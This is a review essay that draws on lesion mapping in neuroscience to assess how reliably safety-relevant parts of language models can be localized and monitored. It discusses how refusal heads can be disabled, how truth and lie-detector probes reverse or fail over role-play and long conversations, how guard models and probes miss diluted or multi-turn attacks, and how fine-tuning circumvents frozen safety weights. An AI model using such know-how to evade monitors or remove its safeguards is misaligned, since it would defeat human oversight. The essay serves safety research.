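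C(*m*, *r*) is the average correlation between activity at *m* and activity in region *r* in healthy people. Every study that uses the same atlas therefore adds up rows from the same table of correlations. If the lesions are many and scattered, the total mostly reflects how strongly each region is connected to the brain as a whole, regardless of the patients' symptoms.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues tested this on lesions that disrupt people's sense of controlling their own actions. They replaced the lesions with randomly placed ones 1,000 times, and the median correlation between the random maps and the original was 0.84. They also compared 102 published or recomputed maps and found an average correlation of 0.40, ignoring sign. That is considerable overlap for unrelated conditions, but it leaves most of the variation between maps unexplained.

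*‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reported the responses. Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard reanalysed their own data and concluded that the maps do differ by condition. Fox helped develop the method and co-wrote the paper by Joutsa and colleagues. He said that users need to test whether a map is specific to its condition, and conceded that his group had never published clear instructions for doing so. Van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can fix a method that draws every map from one atlas. František Váša of King's College London thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

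The formula is consistent with Váša's position. Subtracting one condition's map from another's cancels what they share, and the remainder depends on where the two sets of lesions differ. A map can therefore contain information about a condition even though nobody could identify the condition from that map alone.

Wei and colleagues had a similar problem in Llama-2-chat. To find the weights specific to refusal, they had to exclude those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. Researchers looking for safety heads could also borrow the random-lesion control by shuffling the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among their prompts and repeating the search. If the search still returned much the same heads, those heads would not be specific to harm.

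### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can't use real patients' symptoms to check their methods for locating a function in the brain, because nobody knows the function's true location. In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) simulated the symptoms. They took brain scans from 581 people who had had strokes, divided each brain into 41 regions, and chose one or two regions to be responsible for an imaginary function. They calculated how well each patient would perform, then tested whether four methods could recover the chosen regions from the lesions and scores.

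Two methods examined one region at a time. One compared patients with and without damage to the region, and the other correlated the amount of damage with performance. The other two methods used all the regions together. One trained a program to predict performance and measured how much worse its predictions were without information about a region. The other estimated Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among parts that act together. The table gives each method's accuracy, the percentage of regions it correctly classified as involved or not involved.

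| Imaginary function | Comparing patients | Correlation | Prediction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs one region, all or nothing | 48 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| Declines with damage to one region | 46 | 29 | 96 | 95 |
| Needs either of two regions, all or nothing | 47 | 39 | 98 | 93 |
| Declines with average damage to two regions | 33 | 19 | 52 | 64 |

When a single region was responsible, comparing patients always identified it, but also wrongly identified about 21 of the 40 regions that were not responsible. Strokes follow blood vessels, so they tend to damage neighbouring regions together, and a region can look important because it shares an artery with one that is. Adjusting for the overall size of each lesion raised accuracy from 48% to 71%, still well below that of the methods that used all the regions.

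The results favour those methods, but less decisively than the top row suggests. Zavaglia and colleagues tried two or three ways of preparing the training data for them and kept the most accurate, which is impossible when the correct answer is unknown. Accuracy also fell sharply when performance declined with average damage to two regions, although the methods gave little weight to the regions they wrongly implicated. When either of two regions could support a function, the Shapley method assigned 12% of the importance to wrong regions without noise, 23% with 10% noise and 53% with 50% noise.

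However, a comparison of 13 methods, cited by Zavaglia and colleagues, found no clear advantage for analysing brain regions together. Moore, Rorden and colleagues ran 384,780 simulated analyses on scans from 959 stroke survivors and found that the results depended strongly on the settings researchers chose (*Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion-Symptom Mapping Analyses*).

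### Dividing credit with Shapley values

Removing one part at a time fails when two parts can each do the whole job, as with the two refusal heads whose combined score a later layer capped. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, handles this case by measuring a part's contribution in every possible company. Imagine starting with every part disabled and switching them on one by one in random order. The Shapley value of part *i* is the average improvement when *i* comes on:

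φ(*i*) = average over all orders of [*v*(parts already on, plus *i*) − *v*(parts already on)]

Here *v* is the system's performance with only those parts working. Suppose that A and B can each produce a refusal, so *v* is 1 if either is on and 0 if neither is. Whichever comes on first raises performance from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each has a Shapley value of ½. But removing either one from the intact system leaves performance at 1, which would suggest that it contributes nothing.

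The value doesn't reveal how the parts work together, though. If a refusal needs both A and B, whichever comes on second gets the credit, and the average is again ½:

| | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Gain from switching on A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ |

An attacker who wants to stop the model from refusing has to disable both parts in the left-hand column but only one in the right-hand column. To tell these cases apart, a developer would need to see the model's performance for each combination of parts as well as the Shapley values.

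The other difficulty is the number of combinations. Forty-one brain regions have about 2.2 trillion combinations, but Zavaglia and colleagues had only 581 patients, so they sampled orders and used a trained program to predict the missing scores. Researchers can run any combination of heads in a language model, but 1,000 random orders of 1,024 heads would still take about a million runs for every prompt. On average, half of the other heads are off when a given head is switched on, and a model in that state may not produce coherent text, let alone a meaningful refusal. It may be more useful to calculate Shapley values only for a few heads that researchers suspect can substitute for one another, and leave the rest of the model intact.

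### Why sudden silencing can mislead

Neuroscientists can temporarily silence a brain area in an animal with cooling, drugs or light, and this can have stronger effects than destroying the area. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, reviewed experiments on the auditory cortex. Rodents with permanent damage to the primary auditory cortex could still detect sounds, while temporary inactivation caused mild to severe deficits.

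One explanation is that the animals recover from permanent damage by relearning the task or using other circuits. Another is that sudden silencing disrupts areas that could otherwise work without the silenced one. Some researchers distinguish between an instructive area, which supplies information that a behaviour needs, and a permissive one, which only has to be working normally for other areas to function. They take recovery from a permanent lesion as a sign that the area was permissive. Slonina and colleagues are cautious about this test because other circuits could also take over an instructive role.

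Citing Otchy and colleagues (2015) among others, Denny and colleagues similarly warn that different brain areas can compensate for brief interventions than for lasting ones, and that brief interventions can affect areas the researcher never targeted.

In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* (2021), Andrei, Debes and colleagues used light to suppress excitatory cells in the visual cortex of two monkeys and recorded cells about 0.3 mm away, outside the lit area. Of the 214 recordings there that changed significantly, 42.5% showed less activity at every level of visual contrast. The rest showed more activity, or more at some contrasts and less at others. The monkeys' ability to detect a pattern declined consistently only when activity fell at both sites. Without recordings from the neighbouring cells, researchers might have attributed the behaviour to the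 silenced cells alone.

Silencing a whole brain area can miss a role that silencing a small fraction of its cells reveals. Denny and colleagues describe studies of the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, in which silencing the area generally made it harder to form memories but not to recall them. Yet silencing only the 6–9% of its cells that had been active during learning did impair recall. Denny and colleagues suggest asking under what conditions an area is necessary, rather than whether it is.

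Ablating an attention head in a language model resembles suddenly silencing a brain region, because later layers were trained with the head in place and have no chance to adjust. A large effect could therefore mean that the head was permissive, for example because it added a nearly constant signal that later layers rely on. Researchers can check for this with optimal ablation over a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, which keeps a constant signal and removes only what varies between requests. To imitate recovery from a permanent lesion, they could ablate the head, train the model briefly on ordinary text and test it again.

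### Localizers and cross-task ablation in language models

Neuroscientists use a contrast localizer to find brain areas involved in a mental ability. It compares activity during two tasks that differ mainly in whether they require that ability. To find areas for reasoning about other people's beliefs, they compare activity during stories about someone with a false belief and stories about an outdated photograph. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. The models had between 3 billion and 90 billion parameters.

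They gave the models 10 stories of each kind, and for mathematics they contrasted hard and easy sums. They then set to zero the 1% of units that stood out most and, as controls, the lowest-ranked 1% or a random 1%. Removing the top units did no more harm than removing the control units, and on one mathematics benchmark removing the lowest-ranked units did more harm than removing the top ones. Removing the units chosen for mathematics also harmed reasoning about beliefs more than removing the units chosen for beliefs did.

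A year later, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains. Each task consisted of pairs of problems that differed in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons that most affected the answer. They then replaced those neurons' activations with the activations from the altered problem and tested the model on each of the other tasks.

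| Neurons chosen for | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Overall, accuracy fell by 25.9% within domains and 2.5% across them. This large-scale double dissociation held in every model. GPT-2, an older and much weaker model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else. Shared vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

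However, the important neurons form loose groups with a good deal of sharing between them, rather than separate modules. Two tasks in the same domain had an average overlap score of 12.9%, which means they shared only about 23% of their top neurons. Tasks in different domains had a score of 3.0%, about 60 times what random selection would produce. Some tasks within a domain were very similar, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words, which probably raised the within-domain figures.

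Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle had found weaker evidence of such groups in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). They compared circuits for five tasks about the form of language, such as grammar, with circuits for five tasks that use language to reason or recall facts. The circuits for form overlapped little with the others, but they didn't overlap especially well with one another either. Yet each circuit performed other tasks of its own type better than tasks of the other type. Their circuits consisted of connections, and in the copying study by Bayat Makou and colleagues, connections varied more than the components they joined.

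### Why the studies disagree

Jamaa and colleagues chose units by how active they were, while Han and colleagues chose them by how much they affected the answer. This is probably the most important difference, because an active unit may not affect the output. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) shows that choosing units differently can change the conclusion even within one study.

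One study looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 language models, set them to zero, and measured how much worse each model became at predicting text in the two languages. When the study ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's predictions, removing the Chinese neurons hurt prediction of Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models. Removing the English neurons hurt prediction of English significantly more than Chinese in only five, so only those five showed a full double dissociation. When the study ranked neurons by activity in nine of the models, each result held in seven, and the two models that failed the Chinese test were both Qwen models.

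The number of models that appear to have language-specific neurons also depends on the statistical test. All 17 models showed a significant interaction, meaning that the Chinese and English selectivity scores added up to more than zero, but only five showed both halves of a double dissociation, in which removing each language's neurons does more damage to that language. In Llama-3.1-70B, the scores were +8.8 for the Chinese neurons and −4.2 for the English ones. Their sum is positive, but the negative score means that removing the "English" neurons did more damage to Chinese (although that score was not statistically distinguishable from zero). If Chinese is more fragile in these models, any damage will tend to hurt it more, which is the difficulty problem that double dissociation is meant to exclude.

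Small samples could also have weakened the localizer in the study by Jamaa and colleagues, which used 20 stories for reasoning about beliefs. Wu, Zhao and Chen found that single neurons chosen for responding to one concept looked much less selective on new examples. In one model, the gap between a neuron's response to its concept and its response to others fell from about 6 standard deviations to about 2. Han and colleagues used many matched pairs, kept only problems the model could solve, and tested neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, whereas Jamaa and colleagues removed units from the output of whole layers, where information about one ability may be spread over many units.

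All these differences made the later study more likely to find selective groups, but nobody has varied them one at a time on the same tasks. The ablation method seems to matter less, because Han and colleagues got similar results whether they replaced unit activity with zeros or with averages. For now, the localizers' failure is better evidence against choosing units by activity than against localization. None of the studies tested refusal or compared one token with the next.

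### Damaged models and damaged brains

Roll and colleagues directly compared damage to language models with aphasia, a loss of language ability after brain damage. Clinicians describe aphasia by its symptoms, such as difficulty finding words. The researchers took five models with about 1 billion parameters each and zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer at a time. A separate language model then checked 112,426 of the models' outputs for 21 symptoms, using a test that human experts had helped to validate. The researchers also scored 6,000 samples of human speech, mostly from people with aphasia.

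Damage to attention caused at least one symptom about as often as damage to feed-forward blocks (56.8% of answers versus 59.4%). The mix of symptoms differed slightly but reliably: feed-forward damage led to more vague and off-topic answers, while attention damage did more harm to fluency and word form. Damage to early layers mostly affected grammar and meaning, and damage to the last 30% of layers had almost no effect.

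The models' symptoms didn't look much like people's. Repetitive loops appeared in 43.4% of the models' outputs and 10.9% of the human samples, while word-finding difficulty appeared in 0.3% of the models' outputs and 22.2% of the human samples. None of the 255 model outputs that clinicians labelled matched the template for a classical type of aphasia, compared with 50 of 306 human samples. So a human syndrome is a poor guide to what a damaged model will do. One damaged model, asked to describe a picture, stopped partway through its answer and output a statement that it could not fulfil the request. Researchers who count refusals after an ablation could mistake such a malfunction for caution.

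Models also differ from brains in ways that help researchers. A model's weights are frozen while it is in use, so it can't relearn a task after an ablation as an animal might, although other parts can still compensate within a single pass. Researchers can record every neuron while a head is disabled, whereas Andrei and colleagues had to infer the state of a whole neighbourhood from a few electrodes. Model researchers can also undo each ablation exactly, so they can test the same model on the same prompt with any combination of parts missing. Because they choose what to remove, they avoid the main cause of error in the stroke simulations, which was that damage follows the arteries.

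Even after researchers restore a head partway through a conversation, the vectors the model stored while the head was disabled still influence its answers. To find out whether a head matters at the fortieth word of a refusal, researchers should process the first 39 words with the model intact and then disable the head. To find out whether it matters for reading the request, they should disable it during the request, restore it before the answer begins, and keep the altered vectors.

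## Whether a monitor's signal keeps its meaning as context grows

A monitor that reads the right part of a model can still be useless, because the meaning of that part's activity may change as a conversation goes on. For example, high values along some direction in the model's activations might mean "true" in short prompts but "what this character would say" after ten turns of role-play.

### Fitting a factuality direction

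In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such changes in Gemma 3 27B. They prepared yes/no questions, with "yes" correct as often as "no". The generic ones covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. This shows how the model represents both answers, including one it would not have chosen.

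They then trained a logistic regression, a common kind of linear probe, to predict from these activations whether the answer was true. The probe gives each answer a score φ, which is high if it classes the answer as true. The margin adds up the gaps between true and false answers:

margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

If the true answer to a question scores +3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If they later score −1 and +2, it adds −3. A margin near zero would mean that the probe no longer separates true answers from false ones, while a clearly negative margin means that it still separates them but scores the false ones higher.

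The first test took only three exchanges. The user announced that it was opposite day, and two example questions with wrong answers followed. On new science questions the margin turned negative, and a direction fitted to ethical and unethical answers also reversed. The model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe may therefore have been detecting the answer that the situation called for, which is usually the true one. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the questions to the probe's training data, so that its direction had to work in both settings. They used this new direction for their main experiments.

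### Conversations that reverse the direction

The researchers replayed two conversations as though Gemma had written them, although it had not. One was a published exchange about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model explained the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. At successive points in each conversation, the researchers tested the generic questions and questions on the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

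The margin for generic questions stayed roughly level, so the probe had not simply broken down in long text. For questions on the topic of the conversation, it turned negative in both cases. The model's own answers changed in a similar pattern:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
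| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

A lie detector built on this direction would therefore fail when a developer needed it. The model would make false claims about chakras, and the detector would tend to rate them as true. (The chakras conversation is the clearer case, because the right answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute.)

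The consciousness conversation gave a similar result when held with Gemma itself. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The researchers also added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. In this exchange, the user announced an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier answers. This moved the margin back towards the correct side, but not all the way.

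Stories had much less effect. The margin hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed only somewhat more after one about a conscious language model with the tested model's name. So false statements in the context are not enough to reverse the direction. It seems to matter whether the model appears to have made the statements itself.

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a weaker reversal and the 4-billion version showed little change, possibly because small models use their context less. Qwen3-14B also reversed on opposite day, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with no conversation, which left no reliable baseline for testing it on the longer scripts.

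### Role-play or a change of belief

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adjust to fit the role it is playing, while its underlying knowledge stays the same. The rapid swings in the representations during the argument fit this interpretation, and so does the finding that conversations have a similar effect whether or not the model wrote them.

But a model can play a role without much change in how it represents truth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They applied a truth probe to false claims that each figure would have accepted, for example that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. On a scale where the model's average false statement scores 0 and its average true one scores 1, fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the scores of these claims by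 only 0.05, even though the model identified itself as the character about 98% of the time. Prompting it to play the character also had little effect on the representation. Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples makes a model misbehave broadly, had a larger effect, raising the scores of false claims about historical evils by 0.28.

The role did affect the scores. Relative to their starting point, false claims that the character would have believed scored higher than false claims he would have rejected. The role-play account predicts a difference in this direction, but the effect falls well short of a reversal.

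The two studies used different models, probes and kinds of statement. They also set up the role differently. One assigned it at once with a prompt that names Darwin, while the other built it up over several turns of the chakras conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues put their statements in the user's turn, but report that moving them to the model's turn made no significant difference. Applying both probes to both kinds of role-play would show which of the remaining differences matters.

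The reversal also doesn't show that the factuality direction influences the model's output, because the probe reads it after the answer is in the text. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction at the token before the answer that predicted whether "Yes" was correct. With no conversation, pushing the activations along this direction made the model answer "yes" more often, but after the chakras conversation the same push made it answer "no" more often. After the consciousness conversation the push worked as intended, so a developer testing only that conversation would have concluded that the intervention was safe to use in long contexts.

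They also note that each conversation needs its own set of questions, so they tested few conversations and few concepts. Asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing, and they haven't identified the mechanism behind the reversal. The experiments are good evidence that a direction can reverse within one conversation, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

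### What the training data leaves open

Some of these failures may come from how researchers train their probes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes fitted only in contexts that call for the correct answer. In such data, "true" and "the answer the context calls for" have identical labels, so training on more of it can't separate the two. When the context called for a wrong answer, these probes still picked out the correct one in the middle layers and reversed only in later layers. In Gemma, by contrast, the reversal appeared as soon as a probe could reliably detect factuality, about a third of the way through the network, so choosing an earlier layer would not have avoided it.

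von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Their dataset contains 8,916 responses from three models. In the hardest test, they placed both the ordinary assistant's true answer and the character's false one after the same character prompt, so that a probe could not get the right result by recognising the prompt. Many of the probes failed.

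The researchers built three datasets to find out what the probes were detecting. In each, truth conflicted with something it usually accompanies: a likely answer, the character's own belief, or obedience to an instruction. In the third, the model might be told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and its answer could be "(13)", which is true but disobeys the instruction, or "[11]", which is false but obeys it. Every earlier probe failed at least one test. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts along with answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three.

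All the probes were linear, so the improvement probably came more from the training data than from a better probe design. But the characters came from short prompts followed by a single question, a much easier setting than a conversation that builds up a false position over several turns. Von Klinski and colleagues also count a false statement made in character as a lie, even if the prompt asked for the character. A developer who wanted to detect only deliberate deception would need different labels.

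### Probes trained on single questions

Reversals also occur with signals unrelated to truth. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes to recognise questions that a model can't answer from the information given, such as a mathematics problem with a missing quantity. They applied the probes to 423 conversations in which the user revealed the details of a task one turn at a time. A good probe should indicate that information is missing until the user has supplied enough.

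Accuracy here is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example with missing information above a random example with nothing missing. Guessing gives 0.5. In the middle and late layers of three of the four models, the single-question probes scored between 0.20 and 0.55, so some ranked the conversations backwards. The direction that separated the two states in conversations was 57–81 degrees from all the directions fitted to single questions.

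Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored 0.925–0.935, but how far a conversation had progressed predicted the answer just as well (0.934). Among conversations at the same turn, the new probes averaged 0.79–0.81, and a simple classifier that counted the words in the user's messages scored 0.79. Retraining recovered a signal, but a developer could have got about as much from the text alone.

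*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a similar failure for probes that predict whether a model will decide to intervene in a group conversation. A probe trained on three-line summaries performed near chance on the full conversations. When the researchers repeated the whole analysis on full conversations, they found much the same overall pattern of what the model represented and when. The model still represented the information, but the probe weights learned from the summaries didn't fit it.

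If a direction drifts in a regular way, training on many points in the conversation may be enough to handle the drift. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a separate direction for agreement at each turn of a discussion. The directions shifted systematically from turn to turn and became more alike as the discussion went on, so the paper recommends fitting one direction to all the turns together. Some turns had as few as five examples of agreement or disagreement, so part of the variation may be noise.

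### Recognising a task and carrying it out

A probe can also read information at tokens where that information has little effect on what the model does. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 models worked examples of a task, such as finding the opposite of a word. They copied the activation at the colon just before the next answer and inserted it at the same place in a prompt with no examples. The model could then do most of the simple tasks. The more examples the original prompt contained, the better this worked.

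Activations from other formatting tokens, such as the "Q" that introduces each question, had almost no effect on most tasks. Yet classifiers could identify which of 14 tasks the model was doing from nearly any of these tokens. The model seems to represent the task throughout, but to put it in a form it can use only when it is about to answer. Zhao and colleagues likewise took their directions for harmfulness and refusal from different tokens.

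This is more encouraging for monitoring than for steering, but it doesn't show that one classifier would work at every token, because Li, Campbell and colleagues trained a separate one for each combination of token and layer. In further tests, classifiers transferred between tokens to some extent, and the two kinds of representation partly overlapped.

When a prompt called for several different tasks in a row, the copied activation often supported only the first. The researchers warn that a model may not hold a steady representation of its task, so anyone steering it may need to intervene again at each new step. Their method changes the activation at one token in one layer, so it would miss a representation spread over several tokens or layers. On two counting tasks, the method recovered less than half of the accuracy that the worked examples gave.

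### Methods that treat each token separately

Many researchers look for meaningful directions with sparse autoencoders. These learn a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describe each activation as a sum of a few of them. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out that the training objective adds up a separate penalty for every token. If *z*ₜ stands for the features active at token *t*, this amounts to assuming that

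P(*z*₁, …, *z*_T) = P(*z*₁) × P(*z*₂) × … × P(*z*_T)

In the two models the researchers measured, activations became more complex as the text went on, and the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variation in an activation. These results contradict the assumptions that about the same number of features is enough at every token and that the features at one token tell you nothing about the features at the next.

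Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to ordinary sparse autoencoders, splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. It reconstructed activations about as well as the autoencoders did. The predictable part followed the events of a story and clearly separated the user's words from the assistant's in chats, which the autoencoders' features did not.

Lampinen and colleagues cite the work of Lubana and colleagues in support of their own warning, but that work addresses a different problem. It shows that features depend on one another over time, which doesn't mean that any feature changes its meaning. The method also uses a single dictionary for all tokens, so it could still mislabel a direction whose meaning reversed halfway through a conversation. Lubana and colleagues have done little causal testing so far. In one experiment, they replaced the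 predictable part with a chosen target's, and the model's next word changed as expected for only four of nine targets.

### Guard models that attend to the harm and miss it

A signal can also keep its meaning but become too weak to affect the result. Guard models are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and companies use them to check a chat model's inputs or outputs. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) hid short unsafe passages in harmless Wikipedia text of up to about 32,000 words. It tested 15 guards, counting the strict and loose settings of two models separately. The share of unsafe passages detected fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts, while accuracy on safe passages barely changed.

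Detection fell mainly because the unsafe passage became a smaller share of the text, and only partly because the text got longer. Adding harmless filler lowered detection by 51 points, while filling the same space with copies of the unsafe passage lowered it by 18 points.

In six guards, they measured how much attention the token that decides the verdict paid to the unsafe passage. They scored each attention head by its selectivity:

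selectivity = (attention to the unsafe passage / its length) / (attention to the filler / its length)

A small set of heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, was highly selective at every length. But even a selective head can give far more attention to filler than to an unsafe passage when the text is long. Suppose a head gives each word of a 100-word unsafe passage 20 times as much attention as each word of filler, whatever the length of the text. In a 256-word text, the passage gets 2,000/(2,000 + 156), or 93%, of the attention the head divides between the passage and the filler. In a 32,768-word text, it gets 2,000/(2,000 + 32,668), or 6%.

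In the real guards, the gap between the scores for "unsafe" and "safe" narrowed as average attention to the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its starting level. So a developer's list of heads could be correct at every context length while the guard still misses most of the harm.

The evidence that the heads persist is a little circular, because Chen and colleagues chose them partly for ranking highly at every context length. An intervention gives better evidence that they matter. Multiplying these heads' attention to the unsafe passage by eight raised detection by 6.4 points, while doing the same to random heads had almost no effect. Hiding everything except the unsafe passage raised detection by 22.5 points, so these heads account for only part of the failure.

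That experiment required knowing where the unsafe passage was. A version that doesn't need this makes the selected heads focus more on the text they already attend to most, and it raised average performance on five benchmarks by 12.6 points. Splitting the text into short chunks and checking each one raised it by 21.8 points but took more computation. Chunking suits these tests because each unsafe passage is in one place. It could miss a request that is harmful only when parts from different chunks are read together. The researchers used mostly synthetic texts and say future work should study naturally occurring ones.

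### Probes on prompts of a million tokens

Google DeepMind ran into dilution when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on attacks inserted into software code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The simplest probe scored every token and took the average:

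score = (1/*n*) Σ *w* · *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ is the activation at token *j*, *w* is the direction the probe has learned and *n* is the number of tokens. Suppose 200 harmful tokens score +5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 400 tokens the average is +2, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the attack even though it scored every token correctly.

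The obvious remedy is to use the highest score instead of the average, but a prompt of a million tokens gives a probe a million chances to raise a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues compared many designs, including attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token:

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on harmless multi-turn conversations |
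|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention, weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention, highest score | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Attention, highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |

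The first two rows use the same kind of trained probe but combine its token scores differently. The probe that averaged the scores missed nearly every long attack, while the other caught nearly all of them. The comparison isn't exact, because each design had its own alarm threshold. Still, it suggests that the token scores kept much of their meaning in very long prompts and that averaging hid this. These scores may have kept their meaning better than the factuality direction did because surrounding code doesn't give the model a role to play.

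The design in the fifth row did almost as well on long prompts as a monitor trained on them directly, which cost 22 times as much to train. Both missed more than a quarter of multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and gradually becomes malicious, even though their training data included multi-turn conversations. These attacks may just be hard to detect, since Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 21% when the researchers asked it to judge the same conversations. The fifth design missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

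Even with these gaps, Google found the probes useful enough to put this kind of monitor into its public Gemini products. The best of them performed as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In a combined system, the probe classified the clear cases and a language model classified the rest. This system missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone, though the error bars were wide, and the language model had to read fewer than 10% of prompts.

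Some probes also carry over to new contexts without retraining. *Legible Failures* (2026) used one to detect when a model had mixed up which details in a prompt belonged together. The probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models tested when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the number of competing details changed, and in five of the six when two of these changed at once. None of the changes gave the model a reason to take a different position, so this was a milder test than the chakras conversation.

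However, varied training data may not produce one probe that works everywhere. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the differences in their performance, far more than the choice of layer or training data. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while picking the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 is an upper bound because the researchers matched probes to types after seeing the results. But on synthetic data, probes chosen in advance for a known type of deception also often beat the baseline.

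## Which safety interventions depend on parts staying put

Developers use lists of safety-relevant parts both to monitor models and to change them, and these uses need different kinds of stability. A monitor can flag a harmful reply even if it misses most of it, but an attempt to remove a capability fails if the model can produce the same answer using other parts.

### Removing a harmful capability

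Suppose a developer identifies the neurons a model uses to answer questions about a nerve agent and sets them to zero. This works only if the model relies on those neurons for every such question, however the user words it, and if no other neurons can take over. The second condition is harder to check, because substitutes may appear only after the originals are set to zero.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the layer where activation patching locates a fact is not the layer where editing that fact works best. Finding where a model handles something therefore doesn't tell a developer where to change it. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues cite this result in asking whether a developer can defend refusal by protecting the layers where it seems to be.

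### Freezing weights during fine-tuning

Freezing safety-relevant weights keeps them from changing while a customer fine-tunes the model, but this safeguard works only if the rest of the model still uses those weights as it did before.

Wei and colleagues froze the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat that scored highest for safety and then fine-tuned the model on ordinary, harmless instructions. Afterwards they counted how many harmful requests it answered:

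| Share of weights frozen | After 10 training examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing even two-thirds of the weights barely helped when the model was fine-tuned on 50 or more examples. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites another group that also found freezing insufficient.

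Other researchers have reported success with freezing. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) lists several studies that preserved a model's safety by freezing critical parameters, though it notes that this makes the model less adaptable. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* proposed freezing a block of middle layers, the kind of block whose edges Li and colleagues could not locate exactly. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on a new task. Averaged over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak, harmful requests succeeded 54% of the time with nothing frozen, 34% with a tenth of the weights frozen, 21% with three-tenths and 18% with half.

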